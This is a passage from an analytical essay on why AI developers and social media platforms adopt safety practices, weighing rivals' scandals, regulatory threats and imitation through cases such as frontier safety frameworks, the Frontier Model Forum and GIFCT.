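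The state laws began with a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 after strong opposition from the industry. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, returned with the lighter Senate Bill 53. CSIS reports that legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to that bill in July 2025 and then removed it.

In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The signed law is much less restrictive. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's sponsors complained that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. Legislators in both states were trying to prevent catastrophes that had not happened, rather than reacting to a particular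 company's disgrace.

If the companies hoped their voluntary frameworks would prevent legislation, they failed in both states, though they had more success shaping it. CSIS found that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored the industry's existing practice became law. Lobbying accounts for some of this, and it is hard to say how much the voluntary frameworks contributed.

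Few companies have linked their safety commitments to regulation as openly as OpenAI. In August 2025 it wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

### The threat in 2026

By October 2026, three states had enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The third, Illinois, went further than California and New York by requiring outside evaluation. Its law starts in 2027. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced an enforcement team a week later. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens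 AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The federal government had spent the previous year working against AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

The administration's attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House considered requiring a review of such models before release, CSIS reports, but settled in June for a voluntary scheme. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let a federal centre test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done. Officials were worried about a new capability, and the companies accepted testing without a scandal at a rival.

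The word "voluntary" may be misleading. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (高, 2026) reports that later that June, an export control order forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline, and OpenAI limited the launch of its newest models to a few trusted partners at the government's request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House considered a model a national security risk. In that case the threat to the companies came from powers the president already had, so no new statute was needed.

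The scheme gives the government up to 30 days of early access to a model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026) reports that officials finalised it in August but had not published it by September. Outsiders therefore could not compare what companies had agreed to with what they did.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Fifteen days later, six companies signed the White House accord, and Duball concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The pre-emption model predicts this order of events, but OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had also increased the pressure on everyone involved.

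The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so it was not purely a threat. A bipartisan House draft in June had proposed overriding them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI wanted federal rules to replace the state ones. Gao reports that Anthropic opposed this unless Congress passed something at least as strong, and that it supported giving the government power to block dangerous models. The same bill could therefore frighten one company and please another. The simple model leaves this out because it assumes a single law with a single cost.

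Some lawmakers openly asked for self-regulation after that summer's hacking by AI agents. On 3 September the sponsors of the three state laws called the incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They urged the companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development that outsiders could verify. They said that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but that the agreement should not replace legislation. This threat is weaker than the one in the theory, because the lawmakers admitted they might not be able to carry it out in time.

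The threat of regulation may now be growing. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and says this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. If fear of regulation drives companies' conduct, they should offer more on safety in early 2027 than they did in 2025, whether or not another scandal occurs.

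### Precautions where law is unlikely

AI companies also take precautions when they have little to fear from legislators. On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against helping people build biological weapons. The Senate removed the provision in July, but in May a company that feared only American law could reasonably have decided not to pay for such safeguards.

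The usual reply is that companies follow the rules of the strictest large market they sell in. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version the "Brussels effect". A company that can't afford to leave the EU, and finds it costly to make separate versions of its product, follows EU rules everywhere. States can have the same influence within a country. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) describes New York and California as setting de facto rules for American developers while Congress struggled to agree on any.

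The reply is strongest for work that a company does once per model, such as training it, which is expensive, and testing it for dangerous capabilities. A test that the EU requires therefore also benefits users in Texas. The reply is weaker for anything a company can switch on or off by country, such as Uber's cap on emergency fares. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there, instead of changing it for everyone.

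Some large market is nearly always considering a law, so the threat of regulation could explain almost any precaution. The explanation is more convincing when companies adopt a practice that matches what a strict law requires shortly before the law takes effect, as they did when they signed the EU code.

Anthropic's safeguards fit this explanation less well. When the company introduced them, the EU's duties were still ten weeks from taking effect and the code was only a draft. Anthropic was following a policy it had published in September 2023, three months before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies by the time the Seoul summit opened, more than a year before any law required them.

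## The case that practices spread by example, without a scandal

OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote frontier safety policies similar to Anthropic's without a competitor's scandal to learn from. According to the third view, safety norms usually spread this way. One company works out a sensible practice and others adopt it, perhaps because they respect that company or have hired its former employees. The same outside experts may recommend the practice to all of them, and customers who have seen it at one supplier may ask for it at the next.

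A safety practice can spread simply because managers are unsure what to do and see that a competitor they respect has an answer, even if they don't fear a scandal or a law.

### Three pressures towards similarity

In 1979 Walter Powell, a new assistant professor at Yale's management school, noticed that students in jeans and bright colours changed into white shirts and navy jackets in the bathrooms before job interviews. Harrison (2024) recounts in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* how Powell and a colleague, Paul DiMaggio, went on to ask why organisations also conform.

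*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 article) describes three pressures that make the organisations in a field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, above all the state. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to imitate competitors, and it is strongest when managers are uncertain and have no better guide. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with similar training share ideas about how to do a job properly and take those ideas with them when they change employers.

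New York's public television station, WNET, faced all three pressures in the 1980s. Federal budget cuts made it wary of upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, independent departments with a top-down structure like other broadcasters', which would make it "seem modern". Harrison says that DiMaggio and Powell compared such consultants to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees, because they spread a few models of organisation across the country. An organisation can gain respectability by copying others even if the practice does little, so WNET could have benefited from the new structure without producing better television.

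Coercive pressure here amounts to the threat of regulation, so the case for spread by example rests on the other two pressures, imitation under uncertainty and shared professional norms. Frontier AI seems well suited to both, because nobody has a settled method for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, and researchers move between a handful of companies. Former OpenAI employees, for example, founded Anthropic in 2021.

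### The race to the top

Part of Anthropic's strategy was for competitors to imitate it. Looking back on its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes hoping for a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards, rather than a "race to the bottom", in which each company cuts back on safety because its competitors do. It expected that announcing the policy would encourage competitors to write their own, and that these policies might become voluntary standards or shape future laws.

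The policy was also meant to change incentives inside each company. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not meet the safety requirements for them. A company that made this promise would have to solve the safety problems before building its next model. If all the leading developers made it, competition would be "directly channeled into solving safety problems", in the 2023 wording quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*.

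A simple model, of a kind the sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced in 1978, shows when one company's example is enough to spread a practice. In an imaginary group of four companies, Ash adopts a practice unprompted, Beech adopts it once one other company has, Hazel once two have, and Larch once three have. Ash's decision then leads the other three to adopt it. If Beech had needed to see two others adopt it first, none would have followed Ash, even though the companies' attitudes would have been almost the same.

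The model also works in reverse. If Ash later abandons the practice, Larch sees only two others with it and drops it too. Hazel then sees only one and drops it, and Beech, seeing none, does the same. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy had always included a similar condition, a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. When Anthropic loosened the policy in February 2026, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raised the concern that others would use this as an excuse to weaken theirs.

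### How frontier safety frameworks spread

The idea for responsible scaling policies came from outside the AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, had been "consulting with several parties" about them, according to *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*. When Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023, it credited ARC Evals with the framework that "inspired our approach".

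A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the components of a good policy, with sample language for each. The components included "limits", the test results that would make it unsafe to keep building more capable models, and "protections", the measures needed to contain the risk up to that point. Any developer could have used this as a template.

| First published | Companies, with the number of METR's nine common elements in their frameworks |
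|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic (9) |
| December 2023 | OpenAI (9) |
| May 2024, days before the Seoul summit | Google DeepMind (9) |
| Mid-2024 | Magic (7), Naver (5) |
| By March 2025 | Meta (9), Microsoft (9), G42 (9), Amazon (8), xAI (6), Nvidia (5), Cohere (4) |

The numbers come from adding up the lists in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compared the versions in force that December. (xAI's first version was a draft, which it replaced in August 2025.)

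The timing suggests that example had less influence than the length of the list might imply. At Seoul, companies had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did not follow Anthropic for about 17 months, then all published within about a week of each other just before that deadline. METR's March 2025 edition counted twelve companies with frameworks, and there were still twelve in December.

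Some companies broke the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six signers that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. These eight and the twelve account for all twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so every company with a framework on METR's list had also promised governments that it would write one.

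Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies like Anthropic's before the companies signed that promise, and Google DeepMind did so just four days before. OpenAI, which adopted its policy three months after Anthropic, is the best case for imitation, but President Biden's executive order and a British summit on AI safety also took place in those months. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government that autumn, Anthropic welcomed that the government was already recommending such policies.

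Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. It was well placed to know, but it was describing its competitors' motives and had an interest in taking credit.

### What the companies copied and what they changed

All twelve frameworks include safeguards against misuse of released models, some form of oversight, and a plan for updating the document. Eleven address protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine define capability thresholds, levels of ability that would require stronger protection.

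The frameworks agree less on the promises that could burden a company most. METR found that eight set conditions for halting a model's development, and only seven committed the company to testing that brings out a model's full abilities. Without such testing, a dangerous model could appear to fall below the threshold.

METR's list of elements may make the early frameworks look more influential than they were. The first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies, so it listed what those three had in common. This count would leave out any good idea that a later company came up with on its own.

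Companies also adapted the list of dangers to their own business. Eleven of the twelve frameworks mention biological or similar weapons. The exception is Cohere's. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and its framework instead lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. xAI and Magic rely on numerical test scores much more than most of the companies do.

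Some differences in wording could matter a great deal once a competitor has released a similar model. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so Meta could argue that its model adds nothing unique if a competitor has already released one that gives the same help. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons instead compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so later releases by competitors don't change the comparison.

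Imitation can also spread a design's weaknesses. In 2026 Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Companies that had copied the idea of thresholds probably face the same difficulty.

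There is some evidence that companies copied conduct as well as documents. To meet its own standard, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says some other companies have since introduced similar ones. However, the worrying results of those companies' own tests would have given them a reason to build the same defence without Anthropic's example.

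### Limited release of models that can hack

A more recent case concerns access to models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said was so "strikingly capable" at hacking that it would give access only to a small group of trusted organisations. O'Brien (2026) reports in *‘It’s here’* that this group, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and aimed to secure the world's critical software. On 8 May OpenAI announced a cybersecurity version of ChatGPT available only to "defenders responsible for securing critical infrastructure".

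OpenAI thus adopted a similar practice about a month after its main competitor, and neither a scandal nor a law explains the timing. Customer demand may have contributed. A power company outside Project Glasswing had good reason to want the kind of access JPMorgan already had, and OpenAI could offer it without releasing the model to everyone. If demand did play a part, limited release was a way to win business as well as a precaution.

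But OpenAI might have done the same if Anthropic had released nothing. Any company with a model that finds unknown flaws in software has to worry that criminals will use it. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had caught a criminal group using an AI model to find such a flaw. The government was also watching, and that same week it announced its new agreements to test models before release.

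Anthropic's example may explain the form of OpenAI's precaution better than its timing. Once companies and officials were worried about hacking, OpenAI was likely to restrict its model somehow. It could do this in several ways, such as delaying the model or blocking certain requests, and Anthropic had just shown that a company could give defenders early access and still have a product to offer.

### Sharing information before it becomes a scandal

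Companies can also learn from each other in private. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes what the members agreed to share from March 2025:

- **Flaws in models**, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.
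- **Threats**, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with weapons, advanced hacking, or an ability to act autonomously.

Members share information voluntarily. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of that information, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. All nine are limited to safety and security, so the agreement doesn't allow a member to use a competitor's disclosure simply to build a better product.

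The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" questions in biology and cybersecurity, which either a student or an attacker might ask. By May the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but named none of them, so outsiders can't judge how large they were.

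This channel could be most useful for near misses, since the banks in Kim and Miner's study learned most from near-failures. The Forum argues that voluntary sharing works better for such events than compulsory reports to government, because companies will hold back if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It therefore doesn't want sharing to trigger a legal duty to report. The argument is reasonable, but it also serves the members' interests. If they privately fix a serious flaw, the public never learns of it and can't press companies outside the Forum to fix it too.

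Members also have commercial reasons to keep the channel open. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who extract results from American models to improve their own. This may help the arrangement survive, since a member that left would lose access to this information.

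### Who copies and who does not

Similar documents are weak evidence of imitation when the companies had the same advisers. METR and the Forum were two such advisers. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) claims "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks", and the Forum published a brief on capability thresholds three days before the Paris summit. The six Forum members' frameworks contain an average of 8.8 of METR's nine elements, compared with 6 for the six other companies. The members may have learned from each other or worked from the same guidance. They are also mostly larger companies with more staff to write such documents.

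Law has also made the documents more alike. The EU code calls for measurable risk tiers, and California requires large developers to describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that revised its framework in late 2025 could have modeled it on either text.

The influence also ran from companies to legislators. GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for regulation in several places, and METR hoped in 2023 that they would be a testbed for it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* writes that the case for such policies "heavily depends on them translating into regulation". On that account, the early companies show that a practice is workable, and the law then extends it to companies that would not have copied it.

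Without a scandal, imitation probably works best among companies that want each other's respect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind recruit from the same small group of safety researchers, many of whom would think less of an employer with no framework. A company that hires and sells elsewhere has less to lose by not having one. xAI isn't a Forum member, and it released Grok 4 without a system card even though its competitors had already made the practice familiar. Three of the six Seoul signers with no framework are Chinese companies.

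The three companies that first published frameworks are now trying to set standards together. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. They may agree on rules quite easily, but it is harder to see why xAI or Zhipu would follow those rules unless customers, a law or a scandal gave them a reason.

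## Do social media platforms change their rules when a rival is shamed?

Content moderation is how a platform decides which user posts to remove, hide, label or leave alone. American law leaves most of these decisions to the companies, which set out their rules in terms of service and community guidelines.

Social media is a good place to look for the effects of rivals' scandals because a few large companies face the same journalists, advertisers and legislators, and archives keep dated copies of their rules. On five occasions between 2015 and 2021, several platforms took much the same step, often within days of one another. However, statistical evidence suggests that platforms respond more to criticism of themselves than to what their competitors do.

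### How platforms respond to bad press

In 2024 a team based mainly at the University of Zurich published a large test of whether bad press changes platforms' rules. The researchers collected articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that 26 British and American news outlets had published between 2005 and the start of 2021. They kept the 19,560 relevant articles that named one of the platforms in the headline. They then trained software to judge whether each article criticised the platform. About a third did, and most of those were about Facebook. (In tests, the software agreed with human readers about 80 percent of the time.)

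They compared this coverage with 252 changes to the platforms' user policies from 2007 onwards, excluding cosmetic edits. Facebook made 126 of the changes, Twitter 90 and YouTube 36.

The results are hazard ratios. The hazard of a policy change is the chance that a platform changes its rules in a given short period, such as a week, if it has not already done so since its previous change. A hazard ratio is the factor by which a condition multiplies that chance. A ratio of 2 doubles it, 0.5 halves it, and 1 leaves it unchanged. The last column below applies the study's ratios to a hypothetical platform that would otherwise have a 5 percent chance of changing its rules in a given week.

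| Condition | Hazard ratio | Weekly chance of a change |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of negative coverage of the platform since its last change | 1.06 | 5.3% |
| One more unit of coverage of regulatory action against the platform | 0.87 | 4.4% |
| A competitor has changed its policies in the same period | 0.68 | 3.4% |

An increase of 6 percent is small but compounds, so ten more units of criticism would raise the weekly chance of a policy change from 5 percent to about 9 percent. The researchers reset the count to zero after every policy change, on the theory that a change relieves the pressure. Criticism had its strongest effect in the first three months after a platform's last change, and the effect stayed positive until about the 32nd week.

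Criticism of a platform's policies had no more effect than criticism of the platform in general, and the researchers found no evidence that a platform's profits altered its response. They also found no sign that policy changes caused bad press in the following four weeks.

The 1.06 is evidence that platforms change their rules in response to their own scandals. The 0.68 means that a platform was about a third less likely to change its rules when a competitor had just done so. This looks like evidence against any spread between companies, but the study doesn't settle the question, for several reasons.

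Most importantly, the researchers measured competitors' rule changes but not their scandals. Suppose newspapers attack Facebook for mishandling personal data, and a worried Twitter rewrites its privacy policy before Facebook does anything. Twitter would clearly be reacting to a rival's scandal, but the model could not detect this because it includes no measure of criticism aimed at competitors.

The researchers also did not analyze the content of the changes. If Twitter banned a type of hate speech after Facebook did, the data would look the same as if Twitter had updated its rules on cookies. For YouTube, the researchers tracked only the terms of service and privacy policy, not the community guidelines, which contain its rules on hate speech.

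The study is observational, and an election or a terrorist attack can produce both critical articles and new rules, even if no executive reads the articles. The figure for competitors may also be partly an artefact. The longer a platform goes without changing its rules, the more time its competitors have to change theirs, so long gaps and competitors' changes will tend to occur together. A company that expects a new law may wait for the final text before rewriting its policies, which would produce a ratio below 1 for regulatory pressure even if the law later forced a change.

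Facebook's rulebook supports the finding that platforms change their rules after their own scandals. Social Media Collective's *Facebook's improved "Community Standards" still can't resolve the central paradox* (2015) compares the rules to a "historic battlefield" on which the scars of old controversies remain visible. For example, the ban on images altered to degrade private individuals dates from a controversy over pictures that users had edited to show battered women.

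### Five cascades

Individual cases can show details missing from the statistics, including which rule changed, who moved first and what the companies said about it. The table measures followers' adoption lags from the first mover's announcement, since that is the event they could have copied.

| Trigger | Whose scandal | First mover | Followers' adoption lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen nude photos of celebrities spread online, August 2014 | Mainly Reddit's | Reddit, 24 February 2015 | Twitter 15 days; Facebook 20 days; Instagram within two months; Google Search about four months; Microsoft 148 days |
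| A reporter asks why Facebook allows Infowars, July 2018 | Facebook's | Stitcher, 3 August 2018 | Apple 2 days; Facebook, YouTube and Spotify 3 days; Twitter 34 days |
| A gunman livestreams the Christchurch killings, 15 March 2019 | Facebook's first, then every platform that carried copies | None; eight companies signed the Christchurch Call together on 15 May 2019 | None |
| Mark Zuckerberg defends leaving Holocaust denial online, July 2018; advertisers boycott Facebook, July 2020 | Facebook's | YouTube, 5 June 2019 | Facebook 16 months; Twitter 2 days after Facebook |
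| Rioters storm the US Capitol, 6 January 2021 | Shared, but mainly Twitter's and Facebook's | Facebook, 7 January 2021 (indefinite suspension) | Twitter 1 day; YouTube 5 days; Snapchat 6 days |

When intimate photos of celebrities appeared on Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion boards, critics said it was too slow to act. Six months later, in 2015, Reddit responded to this scandal, which was its own rather than a rival's, by banning sexual images posted without the subject's consent. BetaNews' *Reddit imposes ban on non-consensual sexual content* (2015) quotes the company's admission that "we missed a chance to be a leader".

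It is harder to say why the others followed. Reddit's head of community wrote in an article for CNN (2015) that the company was thrilled to see others, "starting with Twitter", take a stand soon afterwards. But in 2014 anonymous users had harassed several women in the video game industry, and Twitter took much of the blame because it policed its users so little. The Express Tribune's *Twitter latest to ban 'revenge porn'* (2015) also mentions that California had passed a law against revenge porn in 2013.

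It is also unclear whether Facebook changed its rules. It published new standards on 16 March but said that its policies "themselves are not changing", according to DW's *What you can (and can't) post on Facebook* (2015). That would mean it had only made an old rule easier to find. But NNEDV (2015), which campaigns against domestic violence, praised Facebook for actively banning the images for the first time.

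The same campaigners had also lobbied several of the companies. When Instagram joined the others, the law firm C.A. Goldberg credited the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a group it had ties to, with persuading Silicon Valley to act. As with the frontier safety frameworks, a common adviser may partly explain the similarity.

The search engines acted last. Internet Monitor's *Week in Review* (2015) reported on 1 July that Google would remove the images from search results on request, and Microsoft (2015) opened a reporting page for its services on 22 July. This fits the exposure test, since people were more likely to blame the site that hosted a picture than the search engine that led to it. The rule also required little work, as Reddit received only 15 requests from victims in the first five weeks.

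Alex Jones ran Infowars, a show and website that spread conspiracy theories, including the claim that the Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax. According to CNN (2018), the scrutiny began in July 2018, when its reporter Oliver Darcy asked Facebook why it let Infowars publish there if it was serious about misinformation. Facebook replied that banning pages for false news was the wrong approach. It added that Infowars seemed to have YouTube and Twitter accounts too, "we imagine for the same reason" (Engadget, 2018).

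The podcast service Stitcher removed Alex Jones's show on 3 August. Apple removed five of the six Infowars podcasts late on 5 August, and Facebook, YouTube and Spotify acted the next day. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) reports that Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made the decision at 3 a.m. in a hotel room after hearing about Apple's. Such direct evidence of one company's influence on another is rare. But Zuckerberg was responding to Apple's decision, not to a scandal at Apple, and Facebook had been the company under the most pressure in July.

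An Infowars editor called the bans "a coordinated purge", according to PolitiFact. But the bans could have followed one another without a secret agreement, because each company could read about the previous ban in the news.

The companies wrote no new rules and mostly cited existing ones against hate speech. Facebook said that none of the violations behind its decision concerned false news, which was the subject of the original complaint. The scandal changed how the companies treated one notorious user but did not establish a norm about misinformation.

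Twitter held out for another month, saying that Infowars had not broken its rules. It banned Jones on 6 September after he posted a video of himself berating Darcy outside a congressional hearing. DW's *Twitter permanently bans Alex Jones and Infowars* (2018) notes that Republicans at that hearing had questioned Twitter's chief executive over alleged bias against conservatives. Fear of those legislators would have given Twitter a reason not to ban Jones.

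On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook. Users uploaded copies to YouTube, Twitter and many other sites faster than the companies could remove them. Two months later, New Zealand's prime minister and France's president brought governments and technology companies together in Paris to sign the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments to keep terrorist content offline. The signers included Facebook, Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Amazon.

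Facebook was shamed the most, but its competitors had the same video on their own sites and didn't need Facebook's example to see that they were at risk. They also had reason to fear the law, because within three weeks of the attack Australia's parliament made it a crime for platforms to fail to remove such footage quickly, with fines of up to a tenth of a company's yearly turnover.

In July 2018 Mark Zuckerberg caused an outcry by saying in an interview that Facebook should not remove Holocaust denial simply because it was false. YouTube banned such videos eleven months later, as part of wider changes to its hate speech rules, but Facebook did not follow. In July 2020 more than a thousand advertisers boycotted Facebook over hateful content, and Holocaust survivors campaigned for a ban on denial. Facebook introduced one on 12 October, and Twitter confirmed two days later that it would also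 remove such posts.

So for 16 months a large competitor's example was not enough to persuade Facebook. The advertisers' boycott, which was Facebook's own scandal, probably mattered more. Zuckerberg, however, said that evidence of rising antisemitic violence had changed his mind.

**Donald Trump, 2021.** On the evening of 6 January, after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, Twitter and Facebook locked his accounts for about a day or less. Facebook extended its suspension indefinitely the next morning, and Twitter banned him permanently on 8 January. YouTube stopped him from uploading videos on 12 January, and Snapchat announced a permanent ban a day later. All four platforms were reacting to the same riot. The political threat had also changed, because on the day of the attack Democrats won the last seat they needed to control the Senate.

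### A rival's scandal, a common shock or safety in numbers

These cascades have different causes, even though they look alike on a timeline. After the Christchurch attack and the Capitol riot, every large platform was in trouble itself, so each company could have made the same decision without any influence from its competitors.

Facebook's ban on Jones is better explained by safety in numbers, which means that a company already wants to act but waits until others share the blame. Suppose that removing a notorious user would win a platform $10 million in goodwill from advertisers, and that his supporters would inflict $24 million of damage, divided equally among all the platforms that removed him. (These figures are invented.)

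| Platforms that remove the user | Damage to each | Net result for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24 million | –$14 million |
| 2 | $12 million | –$2 million |
| 3 | $8 million | +$2 million |
| 4 | $6 million | +$4 million |

A platform that cares only about this calculation will wait until two others have acted and then follow at once, so a company with different interests has to start. Apple, for instance, earned its money mainly by selling devices, so it had less to fear from angry podcast listeners. The short lags that follow are weak evidence of how much the scandal frightened anyone, because the other platforms already wanted to act before the first one did.

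An Engadget writer saw the same pattern in August 2018, when the companies seemed to be waiting for someone else to act first. Douek argues that public pressure makes acting together the low-risk choice in the most contentious cases. She adds that the same pressure may explain why Zuckerberg hoped to extend Facebook's new oversight board to the whole industry, since each company receives less of the criticism when the decision is shared.

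Two episodes from 2019 come closer to showing a rival's scandal changing what other platforms do. In May, a doctored video made Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, appear drunk. Facebook left it up and received sustained criticism. YouTube and others then took it down and won public credit, though Douek found some of their reasons more persuasive than others. In October, Zuckerberg defended Facebook's decision not to fact-check or remove politicians' ads. Within days, Twitter announced that it would ban all political ads.

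In both cases a company that was not the main target of criticism acted soon after its competitor came under attack. But it may have acted more to publicize how it differed from its competitor than to protect itself. Twitter gave up little by banning political advertisements, since it earned far less from them than Facebook did. Facebook adopted only a weaker version of the ban a year later, when it paused political advertisements after the polls closed in November 2020, and it lifted the pause the following March.

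Of the five cascades, the one on intimate images offers the strongest evidence that platforms changed their rules because of a rival's scandal, although the campaigners and Twitter's own troubles are good alternative explanations. The other four show companies watching each other closely, but they don't show companies learning from each other's scandals.

### The shared database of extremist content

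After Christchurch, the companies also expanded a system that made joint action routine. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is an industry body that runs a shared database of extremist images and videos.

1. A member company finds a terrorist video on its platform.
2. Software turns the video into a hash, a string of characters that serves as its fingerprint.
3. The company adds the hash to the database, without having to share the video itself.
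4. Other members compare new uploads with the database and can block or review any that match.

The method came from efforts to remove images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a program that makes such fingerprints, in 2009. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016, according to Douek. Google adopted it six years after Facebook, even though almost everyone wants this material removed.

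Terrorist content was more contentious, because journalists and human rights groups also share it and governments disagree about who is a terrorist. Executives at first resisted a common database in 2016, but changed their minds by the end of the year, after attacks in Paris and Brussels led EU legislators to threaten a law if companies did not take "voluntary" steps. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in June 2017 (Stabile 2025, *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*).

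Regulatory threat, not a rival's scandal, best explains how the GIFCT began. This is consistent with the Zurich team's ratio of 0.87, because the companies responded to the threat by building a tool to enforce rules they already had rather than by writing new user policies.

In October 2019, a gunman in Halle, Germany, livestreamed an attack modelled on the one in Christchurch. Observers credited the GIFCT's new procedures with stopping the video from going viral. The GIFCT also helps small companies. Islamic State supporters had begun posting propaganda on JustPaste.it, a text- and picture-sharing site run by one man in Poland. He had trouble judging posts in Arabic and might have had to remove all of them. Joining the GIFCT gave him a way to find the propaganda and leave the other posts up.

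### Douek's criticism of content cartels

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek uses the term "content cartels" for agreements between platforms to remove material or people together "without adequate oversight". Unlike conventional cartels, which fix prices in secret, content cartels are public and often popular, which in her view makes their faults easier to overlook.

One fault of shared hash databases is that they spread mistakes. If a reviewer at one company mislabels a news report as terrorist propaganda, the report disappears from one platform. If the reviewer also adds the report's hash to the database, it may disappear from many, and the person who made it will struggle to find out who was responsible. Such errors are common enough to matter. YouTube has deleted more than a hundred thousand videos belonging to the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses. In 2019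 a French police unit asked the Internet Archive to remove over five hundred web addresses as terrorist propaganda, including a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings.

Outsiders also can't tell how well the system works. After Christchurch, GIFCT members announced that they had added more than 800 new hashes, but nobody else could check whether any of these came from legitimate news reports, or what share of the altered copies of the attack video they covered.

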